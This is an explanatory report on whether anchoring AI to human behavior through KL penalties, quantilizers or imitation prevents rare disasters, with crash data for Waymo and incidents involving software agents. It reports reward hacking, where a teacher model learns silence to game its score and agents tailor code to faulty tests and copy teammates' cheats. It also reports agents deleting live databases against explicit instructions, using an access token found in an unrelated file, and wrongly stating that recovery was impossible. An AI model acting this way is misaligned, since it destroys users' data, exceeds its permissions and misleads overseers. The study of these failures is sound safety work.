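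But the same theorem also shows that this guarantee can fail if the copy is even slightly inexact. Suppose a copy takes one action slightly more often than people do and another slightly less often. The first might carry an enormous hidden loss and the second an enormous hidden benefit, which cancel out at the human frequencies but not at the copy's. If the loss and benefit can be arbitrarily large, so can the expected harm. This is an extreme case, and a nearly perfect copy will usually do nearly as well as the original. A heavy tail makes the extreme case more plausible, though, because one rare action can then matter more than all the others together. Real imitators are never exact, and "Why can an AI stay close to human actions and still reach outcomes people avoid?" covers what happens when their errors build up.

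The reply also assumes that the AI acts in the same circumstances as the people it copied, with the same information. On a grid that is fragile one day in a thousand, workers who check its state can put off risky switching on those days. An AI that can't see the state of the grid could also put off one job in a thousand, but on random days. It would take each action as often as the workers do, but run about the same risk as people who never check.

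If the copy is exact and the circumstances are the same, the AI is as safe as people. "Do AI systems have fewer accidents than the people they learned from?" discusses whether that is safe enough. But the circumstances include what everyone else is doing. If 100 firms install a perfect copy of the same trader, each copy will behave just as the original did, but they may all sell at once.

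## Why can an AI stay close to human actions and still reach outcomes people avoid?

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single action can become. The KL penalty, which is more common in training language models, has no such cap. It penalizes the average difference between the new policy and the base policy, which can stay small even when a rare action becomes a thousand times more likely. A long series of slightly unusual choices can also lead to outcomes people seldom reach. And if the base policy is only a model of people, staying close to it doesn't guarantee that the AI will act as people do.

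### Rare events hardly affect the average

The KL divergence of a new policy P from a base policy Q is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all actions x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

The logarithm measures how much more likely the new policy is to take each action. Multiplying by P(x) weights this value by how often the new policy takes the action, so an action that remains rare adds little to the sum.

Suppose people cause a disaster once in a million actions. A new policy causes one once in a thousand actions and otherwise behaves exactly as people do. The divergence per action is then:

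0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

Changing a harmless fifty-fifty choice to 55–45 costs about as much. But if the disaster costs a billion dollars, the expected harm per action has risen from $1,000 to $1 million. The table gives the divergence for larger increases, and for a disaster that people cause only once in a trillion actions:

| How often the new policy causes the disaster | Nats per action if the human rate is 1 in a million | Nats per action if the human rate is 1 in a trillion |
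|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Every time | 13.8 | 27.6 |

The KL penalty for occasionally carrying out a bizarre one-in-a-trillion plan is only two to three times the penalty for causing a routine disaster equally often. A quantilizer's cap would keep the bizarre plan extremely rare. The KL penalty therefore protects less well than a quantilizer, even against the strange behavior that anchoring is supposed to prevent.

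The divergence adds up over a long job. At 0.0059 nats per action, 10,000 actions add up to 59 nats, and a designer who limits the total can be much stricter than one who limits each action separately. But a modest total can still allow a disaster. People who perform the risky action 10,000 times have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster. A policy that always behaves as people do in that 1% of cases causes a disaster every time, yet its total divergence is only ln(100), or 4.6 nats.

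These calculations assume that the policy's own choices determine whether the disaster happens, as when it skips a check or dismisses a warning. This is less true where the outcome depends on a hidden condition, such as whether a power grid is fragile that day. An AI that can't tell when the grid is fragile can't seek out those days, so it can't make each switching job a thousand times more dangerous.

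### Heavy tails make the largest losses cheapest

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when rewards are heavy-tailed, an arbitrarily small change in their distribution can raise the average reward to any level. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, which includes every power law. By their Theorem 1, if Q is a heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite average, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution P whose average exceeds M and whose KL divergence from Q is less than ε.

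The proof works by raising the probability of rewards above a high threshold. As the threshold rises, a smaller increase is enough to reach the target average, and the divergence shrinks toward zero.

The theorem is about rewards, but the same mathematics applies to losses. Suppose the chance of a loss above x thousand dollars is 1/x². A policy can add about $20,000 to the average loss by raising the chance of losses above $1 million from one in a million to one in 100, which produces a KL divergence of 0.082 nats. It can add the same amount by raising the chance of losses above $1 billion from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The divergence is then about 0.00015 nats, more than 500 times smaller. The penalty is therefore smallest for the rarest and largest disasters. Real losses have some maximum, so the divergence can't shrink to zero, but it can become too small to notice.

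When the tail is light, Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 2 implies that a small enough divergence from the base policy keeps the average close to the base policy's average.

The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while doing no more good than the base policy. That would waste the training but would not be a disaster. The version of the result about losses follows from the same proof and is more worrying for power grids and markets.

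### Training has to favor the dangerous action

The theorem shows that harmful policies exist close to the base policy, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary KL penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to settle on a policy very close to the base.

A standard formula describes what the penalty allows if training runs to its best possible result. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses it to compare any two outputs, here called A and B:

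new odds of A over B = old odds of A over B × exp((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β)

β is the weight of the penalty. If the dangerous action and the safe one earn the same proxy reward, their odds stay as they were. To make the dangerous action a thousand times more likely relative to the safe one, its reward has to be higher by about 6.9 × β.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the proxy awards one point for each hour of work saved. Training then makes a shortcut that saves 41 minutes about a thousand times more likely relative to the full procedure. If the shortcut saves no time, training doesn't change the odds. If the designer knows about the danger and subtracts enough points for it, training makes the shortcut rarer. The penalty for departing from human behavior is therefore least useful where checks are slow and nobody has recorded what they prevent.

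Some teams periodically reset the base policy, which lowers the penalty for shortcuts even further. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), the best possible policy after k rounds of resetting is the same as with a single penalty k times weaker. After ten rounds in the example, saving just over four minutes would be enough. The paper also reports that real performance was significantly higher with the resets than without them, which the formula does not explain. A policy can evidently move further from its starting point and still give better answers on average, but average quality is a poor measure of the risk of disasters that happen once in a million times.

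A better proxy can also replace some of the penalty's protection. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but that the penalty became unnecessary when the reward model was retrained to give cautious scores. This is evidence about ordinary exploitation of a score, not about rare accidents.

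### How heavy the tails are in practice

To see whether their theorem applies to current training, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers. They used these models to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. One plot was ambiguous, but they thought a light tail was more likely there too.

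They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring example from this search 1% of the time, its divergence would be about 13 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Exploiting a rare high score was therefore a very inefficient way to earn reward from this model. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and they say a stronger search might find heavier tails.

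These results are encouraging for reward models, but they don't settle the question for dangerous routine work. A reward model's scores can be light-tailed even when the losses they leave out are heavy-tailed. For example, a model that rates maintenance plans from 1 to 10 can't produce an extreme score, but a plan it rates can still cause an enormous blackout.

Limiting the scores can itself cause trouble. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading AI, whose profits and losses have heavy tails. A designer could squeeze them into a fixed range to keep extreme values out of the training reward. The AI would then have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

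Light-tailed error in the proxy isn't enough on its own, either. If the error is also independent of real value, then in theory weakening the KL penalty should keep improving real performance. But over-optimization occurred in earlier experiments on language models. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent, because the features that produce a mistakenly high score may also be features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

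### Penalties that respond to the largest change

The main reply to Kwa and colleagues is to measure closeness differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that give more weight to large changes in probability. At order 2, the formula is:

ln(sum over all actions x of P(x)² ÷ Q(x))

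For the disaster whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, this gives 0.69 nats instead of 0.0059, so a penalty of the same weight would be more than 100 times larger. Higher orders are stricter. At infinite order, the measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability increases, here ln(1,000), or 6.9. Limiting this measure is equivalent to a quantilizer's cap.

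Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite, while limiting the KL divergence does not. In their experiments, higher-order penalties also reduced extreme rewards and brought the proxy closer to a more reliable measure of quality.

However, their proof covers tails that shrink faster than any power law. Evidence suggests that large blackouts follow power laws, so the proof does not apply to them. For a power law, limiting the order-2 divergence restricts expected harm only if the tail index is above 2. Capping the largest increase restricts expected harm whenever the index is above 1, but may allow much less improvement.

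Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the *chi-squared divergence*, which is closely related to the order-2 measure. They trained five copies of a small language model with it and five with the KL penalty, and another model judged the answers against those of the base policy. The typical chi-squared copy won 52.8% of the comparisons, compared with 51.5% for the typical KL copy. The worst chi-squared copy still won 52.0%, while the worst KL copy won only 11.9%. This gain in reliability may matter more than the small gain in typical quality, but five copies of each are too few to be sure of it.

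### Small changes that add up

A stricter measure doesn't help much if it compares only one choice at a time. Suppose that every hour a grid operator adds or removes one megawatt of spare capacity, with equal odds, while an AI removes a megawatt 55% of the time. Each of the AI's choices differs from the operator's by only 0.005 nats. After 400 hours, the operator will usually be within 40 megawatts of the starting level. The AI will have removed a net 40 megawatts on average, so about half the time its spare capacity will have fallen to a level the operator rarely reaches.

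Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where an AI set the insulin doses. The real goal was the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. One AI gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its choices looked similar, but over time the small reductions pushed the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

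The researchers trained AI systems on this task and three others, with a penalty on either actions or occupancy measures. The table gives the typical real performance for KL penalties at the best weight they tried. Higher numbers are better, and the occupancy penalty here counts both situations and actions:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on the real goal |
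|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −43.4 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −2.65 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results. They differed most clearly in the insulin task, where the occupancy penalty allowed a large improvement over the base policy. With the action penalty, the AI did worse than the base policy at all 14 weights tested. In traffic control, the two penalties did about equally well.

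The occupancy penalty also needed careful tuning. In the insulin task, it beat the base policy at only three of the 14 weights. The researchers could identify the best weight because they knew the patient's true health score, which a designer with only the proxy wouldn't know. The base policy in this task copied an automatic controller rather than a person, so the experiment is evidence about anchoring in general rather than about imitating people.

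Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, for every penalty in a broad family based on differences in actions, there is a task in which some policy earns a better penalized score than the base policy but does worse at the real goal. The family covers many measures of difference, including KL and chi-squared divergence, and any fixed rule for turning the measured difference into a penalty.

In the proof's construction, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from a good situation to a bad one, and the new policy doubles that chance. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the two policies differ by only about 0.0004 nats at each step, but the chance of ending up in the bad situation within 1,000 steps rises from 63% to 86%. The proof chooses the length of the task after the designer has fixed the penalty, so there is always a task long enough for the penalty to fail. This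 is a worst case, and an action penalty may work well on a particular job. But work on a power grid never really ends, so small differences at each step could add up to a large risk.

For a language model that only writes text, the choice between the two KL penalties makes no difference. Only one sequence of words leads to each passage, so a model that chooses words as the base policy does will also produce each passage as often as the base policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change once a model uses tools or holds long conversations, because its actions then affect a world that responds in ways the model does not control. Companies now use such agents for long software tasks.

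### Limits of comparing situations

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) questions how much occupancy penalties can achieve. The researchers used four simple games in which an AI moves around a grid and can exploit a flaw in its reward. For each game, they prepared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the flaw, and a policy trained on the real goal. They checked whether any penalty weight would give the third policy the highest score.

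They repeated the check for ten training runs, two ways of adding randomness to the policies and two measures of divergence, which makes 160 combinations across the four games. A suitable weight existed in 42 of them, or about 26%. In one game, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no weight worked in any run.

Good improvements also lead to situations the safe policy rarely visits, so a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit can rule out the improvements too.

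This is consistent with the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, who found partial improvements in most cases rather than the best possible behavior. Opryshko and colleagues compared only finished policies and did not train an AI with the penalty. Such training might have produced a useful compromise between the safe policy and the best one. They were also arguing for their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, their result gives reason to suspect that a workable weight may not exist.

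Even if its occupancy measure perfectly matched that of humans, the AI would still have the accidents that people already have. The comparison also can't account for anything missing from the records, such as a disinfectant's expiry date.

### When the base policy is only a model of people

In practice, the base policy is usually a model that predicts people's actions, because nobody knows exactly how likely a person is to take each one. Cohen and colleagues point out that this weakens the guarantee even if the model is very good.

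Suppose people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000. This error raises the model's prediction loss, as usually measured, by only 0.0001 nats. An AI that takes the action once in 10,000 times has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people. Similarly, the model may give a far higher probability to a plan that people would carry out once in a trillion times. In that case, a penalty for diverging from the model offers much less protection than the one-in-a-trillion figure suggests.

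The mistake is most likely in new situations. For example, suppose a control room's records show operators following the checklist. One explanation is that they always follow it. Another is that they follow it until the first power failure during a solar eclipse, and after that do whatever earns the highest score. If the records contain no such failure, both explanations fit them equally well. A careful predictor should give more weight to the simpler one, but it has no evidence that rules out the other.

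Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program. It gives each program half the initial weight of a program one bit shorter. If the eclipse explanation takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one. After an eclipse failure, an AI could act as the eclipse explanation predicts, and its total divergence from the predictor would be at most roughly 14 nats, however long it continued. Twenty bits is an invented figure, and a real program would probably need more. But the limit doesn't depend on how safely the operators behaved, since they never faced an eclipse failure.

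More records help surprisingly little. There is always some simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and its complexity grows extremely slowly as records accumulate. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The last step of the argument is that behavior that earns nearly the highest possible reward is often simple to describe. This makes the predictor especially unlikely to rule it out and reinforcement learning especially likely to find it.

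### The silent teacher

To test parts of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the teacher's base policy. The teacher earned reward when another program judged the tone of the student's replies to be positive. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the base policy at either 10 or 20 nats for each conversation.

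With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used little more. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee silence every time, but it used almost all its budget to make silence more likely.

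A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model gives it a chance of one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing while the student is talking. If they are right, the AI was further from human behavior than its budget suggested.

The extra freedom also made the conversations worse. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts above the 10-nat teacher's about 85% of the time and above the 20-nat teacher's about 89% of the time. Silence was no less common in longer conversations, even though the same limit on total divergence then applied to more text. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

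The experiment supports the argument only in part. It tested one model on one task, and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, was rude but not catastrophic. Silence was a simple behavior, but its simplicity didn't come from earning a high reward, so the last step of the argument remains untested. The theorem describes a predictor that no real computer could run, and the paper reports that both the model and its training were too weak to show the full effect.

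They propose anchoring the AI to a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure (discussed in "Can an AI learn to ask for help or stop when the stakes are high?"). In 2024 they wrote that all leading language models were anchored to a predictive model with a KL penalty. This may no longer be true, since several open training recipes have dropped the penalty. Training without it avoids the false reassurance but also loses whatever protection the penalty gave.

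### Copying errors that grow

A system that only imitates has no reward to pursue, so it avoids the pressure that silenced the teacher. It can still go wrong by accident. A small error puts it in a situation slightly different from any in its training records, where its next error may be larger.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors grow exponentially with the number of steps in some tasks where actions are quantities, such as how far to turn a valve, rather than choices from a list. An error that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times larger after 100 steps and about 17,000 times larger after 200.

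An AI can stay close to an expert's actions and still reach outcomes the expert avoids, even if those actions are smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away if nobody interferes. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the training records. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system steady but would destabilize the other. An imitator that copies the corrections closely therefore risks destabilizing one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert.

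In a simulated system of this kind, several imitators all strayed further over time than a controller that did nothing. Even random actions did better than the imitators. The case was deliberately difficult, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

The exponential result applies to imitators whose actions are smooth and depend only on the current situation, apart from a fixed amount of random noise. Imitators that plan several actions at once did better in the simulation, as did *diffusion policies*, which can represent several ways of acting in the same situation. Both remedies are already popular in robotics.

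Training records that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the problem, even for a simple imitator. Records of routine work may not, because skilled operators keep the system near its normal state and seldom have to recover from a large error. If the system is naturally unstable, exponential growth in errors can be unavoidable for any method that learns only from recorded examples. In that case, the imitator also needs to interact with the expert or the system.

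Choosing from a list is much safer in this respect. Earlier work that Simchowitz and colleagues cite shows that errors in copying such choices grow far more slowly as the task gets longer, and in some cases do not grow at all. An AI that works through a switching checklist or fills in an order form is therefore less exposed to this problem than one that continuously adjusts the voltage on a power grid.

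## Do AI systems have fewer accidents than the people they learned from?

Some driverless cars now crash much less often than human drivers. For other routine work, the evidence is mostly well-described accidents, and nobody knows how common such accidents are. Driving is a good first example because people have counted both the crashes and the miles. A single trip is also very unlikely to kill anyone, so the danger comes mostly from how much people drive.

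### Copying drivers was not enough

Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, Google and Berkeley tested how well a self-driving car could drive by imitation alone (*Imitation Is Not Enough*, 2022). They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, and the team used these estimates to pick out the hardest segments.

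They trained four kinds of system. Plain copying predicts what the driver did at each moment. MGAIL, a more advanced imitator, also trains in a simulator and learns to produce whole drives that look human. A reinforcement learning system had no human examples, only a penalty for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The combined system copied people and also received the penalty.

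The table gives the percentage of simulated segments in which each system hit something or left the road. All four trained on the hardest 10% of segments:

| Training method | Hardest 1% of segments | Hardest 10% | Ordinary mix | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain copying | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
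| Combined | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined system failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest segments. MGAIL did slightly better on the ordinary mix, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The penalty therefore helped mainly in dangerous situations, which human records cover worst.

Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL did worse there because its training included no signal that collisions are bad. It learned to drive realistically, and a drive that clips a parked car can look almost exactly like one that doesn't. In a small sample, 16 of MGAIL's 40 failures were clips of this kind, compared with 8 of 40 for the combined system.

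None of these systems drove nearly as safely as people. At 2.5% per ten-second segment, MGAIL would fail about once every seven minutes. Some failures happened because the simulator replayed the recorded traffic exactly, so other cars could not brake or swerve. The experiment is good evidence about which training works better, but it can't show how any of the systems would compare with people on a real road.

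### Waymo's crash record

Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Someone dies or has a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
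| Someone has any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The improvement was largest in situations that require constant attention. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected from human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and a careful driver has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

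Waymo produced these figures itself, which is a reason for caution. But it relies on crash reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

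Human crash rates are harder to measure. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

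As a separate check, the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

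The data can't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that the cars were no worse than people. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

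### What the cars have besides imitation

This record is the strongest evidence against pessimism about AI in dangerous routine work. It is weaker evidence for imitation, because Waymo's cars have many other safeguards. Waymo designs them to obey speed limits, and their sensors detect even minor contact. In a confusing situation, a car can request more information from a person at a remote center. Waymo also tests each new version of the software against set criteria before release.

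Waymo's comparison also uses a different group of people from the one its systems learned from. It covers everyone who drives in those cities, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, while Lu and colleagues describe their training examples as expert driving. An AI could therefore do much better than the average driver by driving as well as a good driver does on a good day. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover.

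Driving also lacks most of the features that make ordinary actions dangerous on a power grid or in a market. A crash is obvious immediately and rarely harms more than a few people. Waymo's fleet regularly encounters situations that one driver might meet once in a lifetime, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, so its engineers have plenty of small accidents and near misses to learn from.

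### Databases deleted during ordinary work

Software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, work in settings closer to those where ordinary actions cause disasters. Some have destroyed important data during routine jobs.

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit was helping to build an app for SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. SaaStr had told it eleven times in capital letters not to change any code. On the ninth day, after receiving empty results from the database, the agent ran commands that deleted the database, which held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

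The agent could do this because the app used one database for testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realized. The agent then reported that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got the data back. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would give its customers separate databases for testing and live use.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost data in a similar way in April 2026. The founder described the loss in a post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, the agent found that a credential did not match and deleted a storage volume to fix this.

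The agent did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion of live data. The hosting company, Railway, asked for no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, and it extended this to deletions by software.

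When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence about the cause because a language model may be wrong about its own reasons.

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the lost data. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude could not reach them.

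These cases are mixed evidence for the argument against imitation. The hidden conditions were much like those in human accidents: a shared database, a token with more power than its owner knew, and backups stored beside the original. People also confuse test systems with live ones. But few engineers would ignore eleven explicit instructions, or search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete something without asking. At least part of the problem in the Replit and PocketOS losses was that the agents acted too little like people, and an agent that acted more like a careful engineer might have avoided both.

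### Why the cases give no accident rate

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such losses, which may bias its count. Even a perfect count would not give an accident rate because, as with laboratory accidents, nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Comparing agents with engineers would also require a count of the losses that engineers caused while doing similar work with the same permissions.

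Dividing accidents by exposure still gives a misleading rate if the two don't cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used incident reports and mileage to estimate 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars, compared with 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the reports included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. They also came from several places, while the mileage covered only California. The paper warns against relying on the comparison.

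Safety benchmarks avoid this problem because they give many agents the same set of test tasks, so researchers know how many tasks there were. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 of them. In ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2024, even the safest agent made mistakes with its tools 23.9% of the time. That figure is too old to describe current models. It is also hard to compare with a human accident rate, because test designers look for situations where things are likely to go wrong.

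Models' safety rankings also differ from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. The result was 0.10, no better than one would expect from random rankings. A company that chose the safest model on one benchmark would have no good reason to expect it to rank high on another.

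Those four benchmarks covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. None was chosen to test accidents during ordinary work, which the review treats as a separate category. Li and colleagues also find that the field as a whole tests outside pressure, such as attacks, more than risks that arise within the agent. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when the user is honest and the task is sensible, but the agent is mistaken about which database is live.

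The review does describe one way an agent can become less safe during normal use. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job its software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent carries on without it. This resembles one insider's account of a failed handover at Sverdlovsk, except that the agent is handing over to itself.

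### Is matching people good enough?

If careful testing eventually shows that an AI is exactly as accident-prone as the people it replaces, one could reasonably argue that this is good enough. Society already accepts the human risk, so an equally safe machine makes nothing worse, and insisting on more would needlessly keep out useful systems.

The weakness of this argument is that the number of mistakes per action is only one part of the total risk:

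expected harm = number of actions × chance of a mistake × chance that nobody catches it × average damage from an uncaught mistake

An AI that makes mistakes exactly as often as people do leaves the second factor unchanged, but the other three can all increase.

### More actions at higher speed

The number of actions is likely to rise because agents are cheap and can work continuously. If the accident rate per action stays the same, accidents will rise in proportion.

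More work also produces more benefit, so the added risk may be justified. If one network change is worth its risk, a hundred might be too. But when changes become easier to make, people tend to make less valuable ones, while the risk of each stays the same. A company may also not know the risk, or other people may bear most of the harm, as Optus's customers did when they could not call an ambulance.

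In driving, the improvement is large enough to outweigh a lot of extra travel. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The company says total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this seems to be a miscalculation. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so about 5.6 driverless miles produce as many as one human mile. Injuries would rise only if each human mile were replaced by more than 5.6 driverless ones. If driverless cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers, any extra driving would mean extra crashes.

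The faster a system acts, the more harm a mistake can do before somebody notices. Knight Capital lost about $10 million for every minute its staff took to stop the trading. Citigroup's error involved far larger orders but cost about a tenth as much, partly because its algorithm sold slowly enough for the trader to intervene.

TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged accident of this kind with Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, a supervisor who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,600 files. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes current institutions as assuming that oversight at human speed is sufficient. But speed makes little difference for a single destructive command. The PocketOS database would have disappeared just as quickly if a person there had typed the same command.

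### The same mistake everywhere

Human workers have different training, habits and bad days, so their mistakes are partly independent, but copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake in the same unusual situation.

Suppose 100 operators each look after part of a power grid, and an unusual situation gives each a 1% chance of making a dangerous error. Whether the operators are people or AI copies, the average number of errors is one. If the damage simply adds up, the expected harm is the same whether or not the errors are independent. But suppose the grid can absorb five errors at once, and six or more cause a blackout. With independent operators, the chance of a blackout is about one in 1,900. With identical copies that all succeed or all fail together, it is one in 100, almost 20 times higher.

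Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because they see different information and their choices are partly random. They can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that correct code was certain to fail. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the test and told them to stop and report the problem if they could not do the task properly.

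Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted and see whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Instructions could also increase cheating, even with no cheat in the record. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A badly chosen sentence in an organization's standard instructions could therefore change the behavior of every copy of an agent at once.

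Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them.

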